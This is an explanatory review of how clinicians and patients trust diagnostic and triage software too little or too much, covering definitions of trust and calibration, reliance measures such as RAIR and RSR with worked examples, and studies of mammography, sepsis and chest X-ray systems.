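# Under-trust and over-trust of automated diagnostic and triage systems in medicine

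## Diagnostic and triage systems, and what it means to trust them too little or too much

A diagnostic system is software that uses images, signals, patient records or reported symptoms to name, score or mark a possible disease. A triage system ranks patients or cases by urgency, or tells a person how soon to seek care and where. Hospitals have long used simpler, related software that follows fixed rules, such as pop-up warnings about drug interactions. Most newer systems use machine learning, which means their developers fit the software to many past cases instead of writing each rule by hand.

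Nearly all of these systems advise a person who makes the final decision, so a system's accuracy alone does not determine whether patients benefit. A doctor, nurse or patient can follow the advice when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, and researchers disagree about which mistake is more common in medicine.

### Who receives the advice, and what they can do with it

The most familiar diagnostic systems read medical images. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied one in the German breast screening programme, where two radiologists read every woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software. The software tags examinations it scores as highly unsuspicious as "normal". It also has a "safety net", which shows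 an alert with the region marked if the radiologist judges an examination unsuspicious but the software has scored it as highly suspicious. The radiologist must then accept or reject the alert. Among 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with the software, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer.

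Software that warns of deterioration or sepsis rescans the patient's record as new measurements arrive. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the body's own organs. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a model that runs in two emergency departments in San Diego. Its alert goes to the nurse, who can answer that she will notify the physician immediately, that she suspects no infection, or that treatment is already under way. Both the nurse and the physician therefore use their judgement before an alert leads to antibiotics. Nurses chose to notify the physician about 55% of the time and closed roughly 6% of alerts without answering.

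In emergency-department triage, the nurse also receives the output, but when the patient arrives. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool used in three American departments. The paper's lead author works for the diagnostics company Danaher. The software uses age, vital signs, main complaint and a few other items to estimate the patient's chance of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. Within seconds, it displays a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with reasons in plain language. The nurse may assign a different level, and the choice matters because high-urgency patients go straight to evaluation, low-urgency patients often go to a fast track, and those in the middle tend to wait.

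Worklist ranking requires less of the user. The software screens incoming scans and moves suspected emergencies to the top of the radiologist's list. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026), a review, cites one deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. The radiologist still reads every scan and can open them in any order, but an urgent scan that the software fails to move up stays in its usual place in the queue. Some systems also change how many radiologists read each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes MASAI, a Swedish screening trial in which the software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one.

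Patients use symptom checkers directly. They enter their symptoms into a website or app, such as NHS 111 online in England, and receive possible causes, advice on where to go, or both. They then decide whether to go to hospital, book an appointment or stay at home, often before any clinician has looked at the case.

Both clinicians and patients now encounter large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) reports that developers in San Diego added one to COMPOSER. When the sepsis score falls in an uncertain range, the language model weighs sepsis against conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure or a clot in the lung. Patients ask chatbots questions at home. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) cites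 a study in which experts worried that ChatGPT's answers to patients left things out or were vague and slightly misleading.

*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, distinguishes help with perception, such as marking a spot on an image, from help with open-ended reasoning, such as suggesting possible diagnoses and a plan. The distinction matters for trust because a radiologist can look again at a marked spot, but checking a list of diagnoses may mean redoing the whole assessment.

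### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers use "trust" loosely. Of the 40 studies of trust in medical AI that Mertz and colleagues reviewed, only 15 defined it, and no two used the same definition. Much later work draws on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that covered autopilots, ships and factories. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help them reach their goals when they face uncertainty and are vulnerable. The definition fits medicine awkwardly because the doctor does the trusting, while the patient is usually more vulnerable.

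Reliance is what the user does with the advice, whether following it, partly following it or setting it aside. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, which forms from beliefs about the machine and leads to an intention and then an act. Workload, lack of time and the user's confidence in their own skill also influence this process. A nurse may trust a sepsis alert and still not act on it for an hour because another patient is rapidly deteriorating. A doctor may doubt an alert and order the blood test anyway because hospital policy requires it. Researchers therefore cannot use a trust questionnaire in place of a record of what people did, or infer people's attitudes from that record alone.

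A system's trustworthiness is what it can actually do. Lee and See plot trustworthiness on one axis of a diagram and trust on the other. Trust is calibrated when the two match. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's trustworthiness, and under-trust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds that separate research communities study the two axes. Computer scientists measure how a system performs, human factors specialists measure how it appears to its users, and the results rarely concern the same task.

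Calibration on average is a weak requirement. Lee and See also ask for resolution, where trust changes about as much as capability does, and specificity, where trust depends on the particular function and moment. A radiologist might reasonably trust a tool on clean scans and doubt it on scans taken after surgery. A radiologist who trusted it moderately on both could be well calibrated overall but trust it too little on the clean scans and too much on the others.

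The names for these failures come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or can bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. Parasuraman and Riley argue that designers often cause these false alarms by setting the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Lee and See give an example of each failure from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a broken navigation system for 24 hours and ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. In medicine, Wong and colleagues contrast the many drug-safety warnings that doctors override with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software failures severely harmed patients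 while operators relied on it too heavily. Neither example involves a diagnostic system, but the same pattern applies to them.

### Four outcomes for one head scan

Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it. That gives four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Good advice used | Good advice lost (disuse) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Error adopted (misuse) | Error caught |

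Suppose a 74-year-old woman on a blood thinner falls at home and hits her head. The emergency department scans her at 2 a.m., and software flags a possible bleed inside her skull.

Suppose first that the patient is bleeding. If the radiologist checks the area the system marked and agrees, the report goes out within minutes, and the doctors reverse the blood thinner and call a neurosurgeon. If the radiologist has already dismissed several false flags that night and assumes this is another, the patient may be sent to an ordinary ward while the bleed grows.

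If there is no bleed and the software has flagged a harmless calcium deposit, a radiologist who accepts the flag sets off the same treatment in a woman who needed her blood thinner, and stopping it puts her at risk of a stroke. A radiologist who rejects the flag reports a normal scan, but the false flag can still slow the reading. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) summarises an evaluation of one commercial tool in which the median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds for scans with a false flag.

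One bad outcome does not show that the user's trust was wrong. It is reasonable to follow advice that is right 99 times in 100, even though doing so will lead to one error. Misuse and disuse can be identified only over many cases, and even then the overall rate of acceptance can mislead. If a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor also follows it in 90 of 100 but picks the cases at random, the doctor will on average accept 9 wrong answers and reject 9 right ones, making 18 errors. Following the system every time would produce 10. Later work has developed measures of reliance that detect this problem by taking into account what the user thought before seeing the advice.

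### When the system is silent

The woman with the head injury could also be harmed if she is bleeding and the software flags nothing. The radiologist, reassured, might read the scan quickly and miss the bleeding. This too is a case of accepting wrong advice, but the radiologist has treated the lack of an alarm as evidence of health rather than acted on a false finding.

Human-factors researchers have long distinguished the two. They often call responding to an alarm "compliance" and reserve "reliance" for depending on the system when it gives no alarm, a narrower use of the word than Lee and See's. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) explains that the difference matters because false alarms make people less responsive to alarms, the "cry-wolf" effect, while misses make them less willing to depend on the system's silence. A nurse can therefore under-trust a system's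 alarms and over-trust its silence during the same shift.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that medicine has neglected cases where software misses a finding and raises no flag. They imagine software that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays, in a department that requires radiologists to write down their own opinion before they view any flagged finding. When the software misses a nodule, no flag appears, so the safeguard is never triggered, and the incident report records a human oversight without mentioning the software. They also suspect that the danger grows as people trust a system more. Nobody has yet tested this proposal, and the thought experiment depends on a safeguard that covers only flagged cases. Having radiologists record an opinion on every scan before seeing any output would also cover unflagged cases, but would take more time.

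Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists in the German screening study spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a tag. The difference could reflect misplaced reassurance, or just that clean images are quick to read. The radiologists did not all defer to the tag. They sent 8,032 "normal" examinations for further discussion and found 20 cancers among them.

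### Who decides that the advice was right

To judge whether a system's advice is right, researchers need a separate way of establishing the truth, called the reference standard. This might be a biopsy or the agreement of several experts who study the scan without time pressure. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease, by that standard, whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya and colleagues, 2025) cites sensitivities of 92% to 98.1% and specificities of 89.7% to 96%, against expert consensus, for software that detects bleeding in the skull. If software with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 96% screens 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a bleed, it finds 92 bleeds, misses 8 and raises 36 false flags. Lowering the threshold for a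 flag would find more of the bleeds but raise more false flags.

Sepsis has no definitive test like a biopsy, so researchers judge alerts against a definition of sepsis, and definitions differ. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a widely used model, made by the records company Epic, on 198,494 hospital visits and scored it against three established definitions. There were 5,832 sepsis cases under one definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third. An alert can be correct under one definition and false under another, so the researcher's choice of definition can determine whether a nurse's dismissal of it counts as disuse or as catching an error.

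How much a system deserves trust also varies by site. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the same Epic model, which 731 hospitals use, at four American health systems. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the model falsely flagged from about 4% to about 17% of patients without sepsis, depending on the site. A doctor who moved between these sites would need to adjust how much they trusted the model.

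Trusting these systems too little or too much can kill patients. Boussina and colleagues cite an estimate that 48.9 million people develop sepsis each year and about 11 million die. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A nurse can delay treatment by dismissing a correct alert or by assuming that a patient is safe because no alert appeared. Accepting a false alarm can harm patients through unnecessary antibiotics, an unnecessary operation, or the needless stopping of a blood thinner. Studies are less likely to measure this harm. Boussina and colleagues, for instance, did not measure how their alert affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

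### Three views of the problem

One view is that clinicians trust these systems too little. On this view, the main harm comes from ignoring correct advice, and medicine would improve if doctors and nurses followed accurate software more often.

Others hold that clinicians trust the systems too much. They worry that users will accept a system's errors, including its failures to flag a problem, and want users to be more cautious.

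A third group thinks the main problem is that users cannot tell good advice from bad, rather than how much they trust it overall. The same person then rejects some good advice and follows some bad advice, and raising or lowering their trust across the board only trades one mistake for the other.

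## Studies that raise trust and studies that measure calibration

To choose between these three views, researchers have to compare how much people trust a system with how well it performs. Many studies of trust in medicine measure only trust. In these trust-raising studies, researchers change a system, for example by adding an explanation or a friendlier interface, and test whether people then trust it more. Such a study can be well designed, but more trust helps patients only if people trusted the system too little to begin with. In a calibration study, researchers also establish how well the system performs, so they can tell whether a change in trust brought it closer to the system's performance or further from it.

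Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, looked for calibration studies in every field that uses automation, from baggage screening to self-driving cars. Their searches returned more than 1,000 papers, and 96 met their criteria. Only two of the 96 were about medicine, one on diagnosis and one on triage by robot.

### What the survey counted, and what its authors guessed

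The survey's main criterion was that researchers measure trust, define or vary what the system could do, and compare the two. They could measure trust through questionnaires, behavior, or bodily signals such as brain activity. Most controlled the system's ability by deliberately introducing errors. In one experiment, different people worked with a system that was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. In another, the same people used a system as its reliability fell from 100% to 67%, then 50%, and finally zero.

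A study that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation did not qualify. Even if trust rose, nobody could judge whether the increase was justified without knowing what the system could do.

While sorting the papers, Wischnewski and colleagues noticed that various health papers failed on this point because the researchers had tried to raise trust regardless of what the system could do. Wischnewski's group speculated that researchers may concentrate on raising trust because people generally under-trust automation in health. In research on automated driving, the group saw many efforts to reduce misplaced trust instead.

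This is a guess about why researchers chose their goal, and the excluded papers cannot confirm it. Researchers can identify under-trust only by comparing trust with performance, and these papers were excluded because they did not make that comparison. Other explanations fit just as well. A hospital that has paid for a system wants its staff to use it, and a researcher may assume that reluctance is the problem.

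The count of two also has limits. The search ended on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it missed later work on chatbots that answer medical questions. The search terms included "trust calibration", "appropriate trust" and "overtrust", so it could also have missed health papers that used none of the listed phrases. All 96 papers reported laboratory or online studies rather than field studies, and only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts.

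### A human face on the same advice

A recent experiment shows how much trust can change when the system's ability plays no part. Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, showed 80 students in Shenzhen still mock-ups of a medical chatbot. The students wore glasses that tracked their gaze and imagined consulting the chatbot about their health, but they could not type anything.

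The researchers varied the chatbot's picture and whether its replies included sympathetic phrases, such as acknowledging that the user sounded worried. The picture was a photograph of a woman's face, a cartoon face or an abstract icon. The medical information was the same with and without the sympathy. After each mock-up, the students rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7, partly by stating whether they believed the chatbot's recommendations were generally reliable.

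Both changes greatly raised trust. Students trusted the chatbot most when it had a photograph and least when it had an icon. Sympathetic wording raised trust whatever the chatbot looked like, especially with the photograph. Students' stated intention to use the chatbot followed the same pattern. Worryingly, they fixed their eyes on the text of the conversation about a third less often when the chatbot had a photograph than when it had an icon, after adjusting for the size of each area of the screen.

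Ouyang and colleagues did not vary or measure the chatbot's accuracy, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was an improvement. A friendly face might get more people to a doctor in time if the chatbot gave excellent advice that they tended to ignore, but it would make the chatbot more dangerous if the chatbot often missed heart attacks. The researchers recognise this and argue that designers should aim for trust that fits the system's capabilities, not for as much trust as possible. Wischnewski and colleagues use the term "unwarranted trust" for trust that comes from a system's reputation or human-like appearance, since neither makes the system more reliable.

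It is also unclear whether the students would have acted on their ratings. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, described in the survey, people rated a more human-like system as more benevolent but did not rely on it more.

### Asking people whether their trust is calibrated

Some researchers use "calibration" without comparing people's trust with how well the system works. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, most of them aged 20 to 30. Each person picked any one AI system they had used and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. Rehman did not record which systems they picked or measure how well any of them worked. In this study, "trust calibration" means whether people think they trust the system about as much as it deserves and can tell when to rely on it.

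People who trusted their system more also rated their calibration higher on the questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.63. Extra trust improves calibration in people who trust a system too little and worsens it in people who already trust it too much, so real calibration should rise with trust only if nearly everyone starts with too little. Rehman acknowledges the simpler explanation that people who trust a system also feel confident that they are right to do so, even when they trust it too much.

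Suppose two people use a chatbot that answers 70% of their questions correctly. One is sure it is almost always right. The other checks every answer and wonders whether that is necessary. The first would get the higher calibration score on the questionnaire, although the second judges the chatbot more accurately.

Rehman states these limits in both the abstract and the text. Rehman also advises developers in health care and other fields to give users information about a system's accuracy along with its explanations. The advice is sensible, but the survey did not test it.

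### What questionnaires can show

Even a good questionnaire measures only an attitude. The most common one in the 96 papers was Jian and colleagues' Trust in Automation scale, which 16 studies used and Ouyang and colleagues adapted for their chatbot. Other researchers asked a single question of their own. Questionnaires can show whether people feel comfortable with a system, which matters because a doctor who distrusts a system may refuse to open it. They are much less useful for predicting what someone will do with a particular piece of advice.

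*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a weak correlation, about 0.43, between participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reported reliance accounted for only 18% of the differences between people. Bauhs and Cooke found a gap between belief and behaviour as early as 1994. In their experiment, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice, as described in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024).

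A questionnaire may also measure something other than trust. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers and found that experimenters often left out one or more of the elements that define trust (vulnerability, positive expectations and an attitude towards the system). They advise researchers to ensure that participants have something to lose. The students in Shenzhen had no symptoms and bad advice could not harm them, so their ratings may have reflected how pleasant they found the chatbot.

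Trust and accuracy are also often measured in different units. If doctors give a system an average trust score of 5.2 out of 7 and it is right in 90% of cases, nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the doctors trust it too much. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people how many cases out of 100 they expect the system to get right and comparing their answers with the number it does get right.

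### Why comparing groups cannot show too much or too little trust

Most researchers in the survey tested calibration by giving some people a reliable system and others an unreliable one. They concluded that trust was calibrated if people trusted the reliable system more. Wischnewski and colleagues accept this as a form of matching, but say its main weakness is that it shows only which system people trust more, not whether they trust either one too much or too little.

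Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and researchers ask users how often they expect each to be right. All three results below would pass the test.

| Users expect of the 90% system | Users expect of the 60% system | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | They trust both too much |
| 70% | 40% | They trust both too little |
| 80% | 70% | They trust the better system too little and the worse one too much |

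In each row, users correctly see which system is better. But a hospital deciding whether to encourage its staff or warn them would need opposite advice in the first two rows. According to the survey, some experimenters found the pattern in the last row, where people over-trust unreliable systems and under-trust reliable ones.

Correlation gives researchers more information because it shows how closely trust follows a system's ability across several levels, but it can be perfect even when trust is miscalibrated. Someone who always expects a system to be right 20 percentage points more often than it is will have a perfect correlation and will always trust the system too much. The correlation can also be perfect for someone whose trust changes only half as much as the system's reliability. Merritt and colleagues, who used a measure of this kind, warned that people whose trust is very sensitive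 to reliability may overreact when reliability changes.

A third group of researchers worked out what an ideal user would do and measured how far real people departed from it. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, people searched images for dangerous vehicles. They could check each image themselves or hand it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the best number of images to hand over. In one condition, handing over 18 images counted as over-trust and handing over 10 counted as under-trust.

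This method does show the direction of the error, at least in behaviour. But people may hand over work because they are tired or busy, without trusting the machine any more than before. The ideal also depends on the rewards the experimenters choose. It would be much harder to calculate in an emergency department, where a nurse must weigh a delay for one patient against a missed diagnosis in another.

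### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Researchers can often see only what the system advised and what the clinician decided. The simplest measure is then the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the system's advice. It is easy to calculate from hospital records, and a sudden fall may be a useful sign that something has gone wrong.

The agreement rate is a poor measure of reliance, because people often agree with a system without relying on it. A radiologist who would have called a scan normal anyway agrees with software that calls it normal. Agreement is also only loosely related to the quality of decisions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider ten yes-or-no decisions in which the system is right seven times and the person follows it seven times. If the person follows all seven correct recommendations and overrides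 the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. If they instead follow the three wrong recommendations and four of the correct ones, only four decisions are right. The agreement rate is 70% in both cases.

Final accuracy alone can mislead too. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who use this system at random, following half of its advice and getting half of their decisions right. Two explanations of the advice each raise accuracy to 60%. With one, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the other, they follow 90%, and all the advice they reject is correct. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would rate the explanations equally good, although one made people much better at spotting errors and the other made them defer more.

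Researchers can measure reliance more accurately by recording people's judgements before showing them the advice. They can then calculate the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions in which the user switched to the system's answer, divided by the number in which the two disagreed at first. This excludes cases where the user had already chosen the system's answer, but it does not distinguish switches that corrected a mistake from those that created one.

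Weight of advice is a similar measure for numerical judgements. It is the distance the person moved towards the advice, divided by the distance between their original estimate and the advice. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of sepsis at 20%, the system estimates 60%, and the doctor settles on 30%. The doctor has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean the doctor had ignored the system, and a weight of 1 would mean the doctor had adopted its estimate.

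This measure shows how much influence a system has, including partial influence that a yes-or-no measure would miss, but not how much it should have. A weight of 0.25 might be too low for an excellent sepsis model and too high for a bad one, and the calculation is the same whether or not the patient has sepsis.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that use the person's initial answer, the system's advice and the person's final answer. They excluded every case in which the person and the system initially agreed, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgment. That leaves two kinds of disagreement.

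When the person was wrong and the system was right, the person ought to switch. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, is the share of these cases in which they did:

RAIR = (person wrong, system right, person switches to the right answer) ÷ (person wrong, system right)

When the person was right and the system was wrong, the person ought to stand firm. Relative self-reliance, or RSR, is the share of these cases in which they did:

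RSR = (person right, system wrong, person keeps the right answer) ÷ (person right, system wrong)

Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never switches has the reverse. A coin-tosser would score 50% on both. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad can score well on both, so researchers need to report the two together. If one goes up and the other goes down, people have changed how much they rely on the system without necessarily getting better at judging it. This happened in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) when participants saw explanations that included examples. A combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an overall score for appropriate reliance rose although people distinguished right advice from wrong no better than before.

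Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, while the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Average trust ratings were nearly identical, at 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, out of 7. RAIR, however, was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, while RSR barely differed. A researcher relying on the trust questionnaire alone would have concluded that highlighting made no difference. The difference in RAIR was only just statistically significant, though, so the result needs to be replicated.

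The experiment also shows that measuring RSR requires many AI errors. The AI judged 86% of reviews correctly, but the researchers selected the reviews so that it was wrong on half of those that people saw. Errors are harder to collect with a good medical system. If a clinician is right and the system wrong in 8% of cases, a test with 50 scans will contain only about four such cases for each clinician. Researchers can add more of the system's errors to the test, but the system will then be less accurate than it would be at work, and clinicians may notice.

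Both measures also require people to make a judgement before they see the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that in many real settings people see the advice from the start, and that people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it. If so, studies that use this method will find less reliance than occurs in ordinary practice. Some medical software does show its advice second, however, such as the safety-net alert in the German breast screening programme, which appears only after the radiologist has made a judgement. To calculate something like RAIR from these alerts, researchers would need to know how many women had cancer when radiologists rejected the alert, and some of those cancers would be found only if the women were diagnosed later.

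These measures have spread quickly, though mostly outside medicine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. In 20 of the 22, the participants were laypeople or online workers, and many had no experience of the task. Trained doctors have better grounds for resisting bad advice, and may also be more reluctant to accept good advice, so the typical scores from these experiments may not apply to clinicians.

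### When there is no agreed right answer

RAIR and RSR, like every other test of calibration, work only if someone can say whether the advice was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have extended the idea of calibration too far by applying it to fields such as medical diagnosis. The idea began with operators of industrial machines, who had a clear task and known options. Benk and Sokol call this a small-world problem. In a large-world problem, people may not know all the options or may still be working out what they want, and the advice can change their goals.

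In one example, a hiker asks an AI system for the shorter of two paths in bad weather. The system answers correctly and the hiker takes that path, but it has no shelter, the storm gets worse, and the hiker slips and is injured. The hiker's trust matched the system's ability to find the shorter path, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about.

Medicine has both well-defined and ill-defined problems. Experts can usually agree afterwards on whether there was blood inside a patient's skull, but whether a frail 88-year-old should have surgery for that bleed depends on the patient's values and on risks that nobody can estimate well. Sepsis falls in between because its definitions differ. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit calibration studies to questions with a defensible reference standard, and to be wary when researchers call a treatment recommendation simply "correct". It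 is weaker against studies of image reading, where most of the medical evidence on reliance comes from tasks with a fixed question. Benk and Sokol themselves accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

### One clinician, three verdicts

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same clinician even when every case has a clear right answer and every judgement is recorded. Suppose a clinician and a system each judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. The clinician working alone is right in 80% of them and the system in 90%. Their errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to fail on a case that the clinician finds hard.

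The clinician and the system are both right in 720 cases and both wrong in 20. They agree in these 740 cases, and we can assume the clinician keeps the shared answer. They disagree in the other 260, where the system is right in 180 and the clinician in 80.

Now suppose that, when the two disagree, the clinician accepts the system's advice in 65% of the cases where it is right and rejects it in 65% of the cases where it is wrong, so that RAIR and RSR are both 65%. In the 180 cases where only the system is right, the clinician switches to the correct answer in 117 and keeps the wrong one in 63. In the 80 cases where only the clinician is right, the clinician keeps the correct answer in 52 and switches to the wrong one in 28. The clinician therefore ends up with 720 + 117 + 52 = 889 correct answers, or 88.9%, which is much better than the clinician's 80% alone but slightly worse than the system's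 90% alone.

Three researchers could describe this clinician in three ways.

| Method | Good advice lost | Bad advice adopted | Apparent problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the errors that follow a disagreement | 63 cases | 28 cases | Under-trust |
| Take the share of all right advice rejected and all wrong advice accepted | 63 of 900 (7%) | 48 of 100 (48%) | Over-trust |
| Take the shares among disagreements only (RAIR and RSR) | 63 of 180 (35%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | Neither |

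A researcher who counts errors finds more than twice as many missed corrections as harmful reversals, even though the clinician is as good at accepting correct advice as at rejecting incorrect advice. The difference arises only because the system is more accurate than the clinician and so has more chances to help than to harm.

The researcher in the middle row gets the opposite result by including the cases in which the clinician and the system agreed. The clinician seems to accept nearly half of all wrong advice, but would have got 20 of those 48 cases wrong without any system. Right advice is usually advice that the clinician already agreed with, which makes the rejection rate look tiny. Raees and Papangelis call this scoring method the traditional view, and ten of their 22 experiments used it. Schemmer and colleagues developed RAIR and RSR partly to avoid it.

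The agreement rate would not show how much the clinician relies on the system. The clinician's final answer matches the system's in 885 cases, or 88.5%, but in 740 of those cases they had agreed before the clinician saw the advice.

The error count still helps to show whether this clinician would do better by deferring more. The clinician kept their own judgment in 115 disagreements, wrongly in 63 and rightly in 52, so the system was right in 55% of them. Deferring every time would raise accuracy from 88.9% to 90%. In that sense the clinician relies on the system too little, given how well they can judge its advice.

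That conclusion depends on treating all errors as equally bad. Complete deference would gain 63 correct answers and lose 52. If adopting one of the system's errors did patients at least a quarter more harm than missing one of its corrections, the clinician would do better to carry on as before. Learning to judge the advice better would let the clinician accept more corrections without adopting more errors. If the clinician's RAIR and RSR both rose to 75%, accuracy would reach 91.5%, higher than the clinician or the system could achieve alone.

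The balance between the two kinds of error also reverses if the accuracies are swapped. Suppose the clinician is right in 90% of cases and the system in 80%, while RAIR and RSR both stay at 65%. This gives 28 missed corrections and 63 harmful reversals, so the clinician would have done better without the system. The same clinician, handling advice in the same way, appears to under-trust a system that is more accurate than they are and to over-trust one that is less accurate.

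## The case that clinicians under-trust diagnostic systems

The argument that clinicians trust diagnostic systems too little starts from several experiments in which the software was more accurate than most of the clinicians it advised. The clinicians did little better with the software than without it, and worse than the software alone, though they could have matched it by copying its answers. If these results are typical, warning clinicians against trusting software too much could make medicine worse.

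### An AI that outperformed most radiologists and did not help them

In the most detailed of these experiments, described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. Every radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This two-by-two design let the researchers measure the effects of the AI and the history separately.

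The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability of each condition from the image alone. The radiologists also gave probabilities, using a slider, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

Most radiologists saw different patients in each condition. But 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These two groups show how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI.

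Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the reference standard was the judgment of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. A condition counted as present if the average of their estimated probabilities was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

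The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 85% of the time. Combining each radiologist's own estimate with the AI's in a statistical formula raised the AUC to 0.88. The radiologists' estimates therefore contained information that the AI's lacked, and a person who used both well would have been more accurate than either alone.

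Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's, shrinking the average gap by 18%, but did not significantly reduce their average error. Seeing the clinical history reduced that error by 4%, so the radiologists in this experiment could use extra information to improve their accuracy, but did not manage to do so with the AI's predictions.

On average, the AI made little difference because its gains and losses offset each other. It helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when its prediction was intermediate. It helped radiologists who had been unsure and worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. About 48% of radiologists improved with it.

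A wider analysis of the same data, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), is slightly more favorable to the AI. It included all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions, and found that accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with the AI. Some of that increase could come from the group who always saw the AI on their second reading. Martin also found that, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. This makes sense, because radiologists who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to rely on it.

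### Automation neglect

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal user who combines evidence by Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to state in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is in a patient with the condition than in one without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the researchers then allowed each part to have its own weight:

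log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

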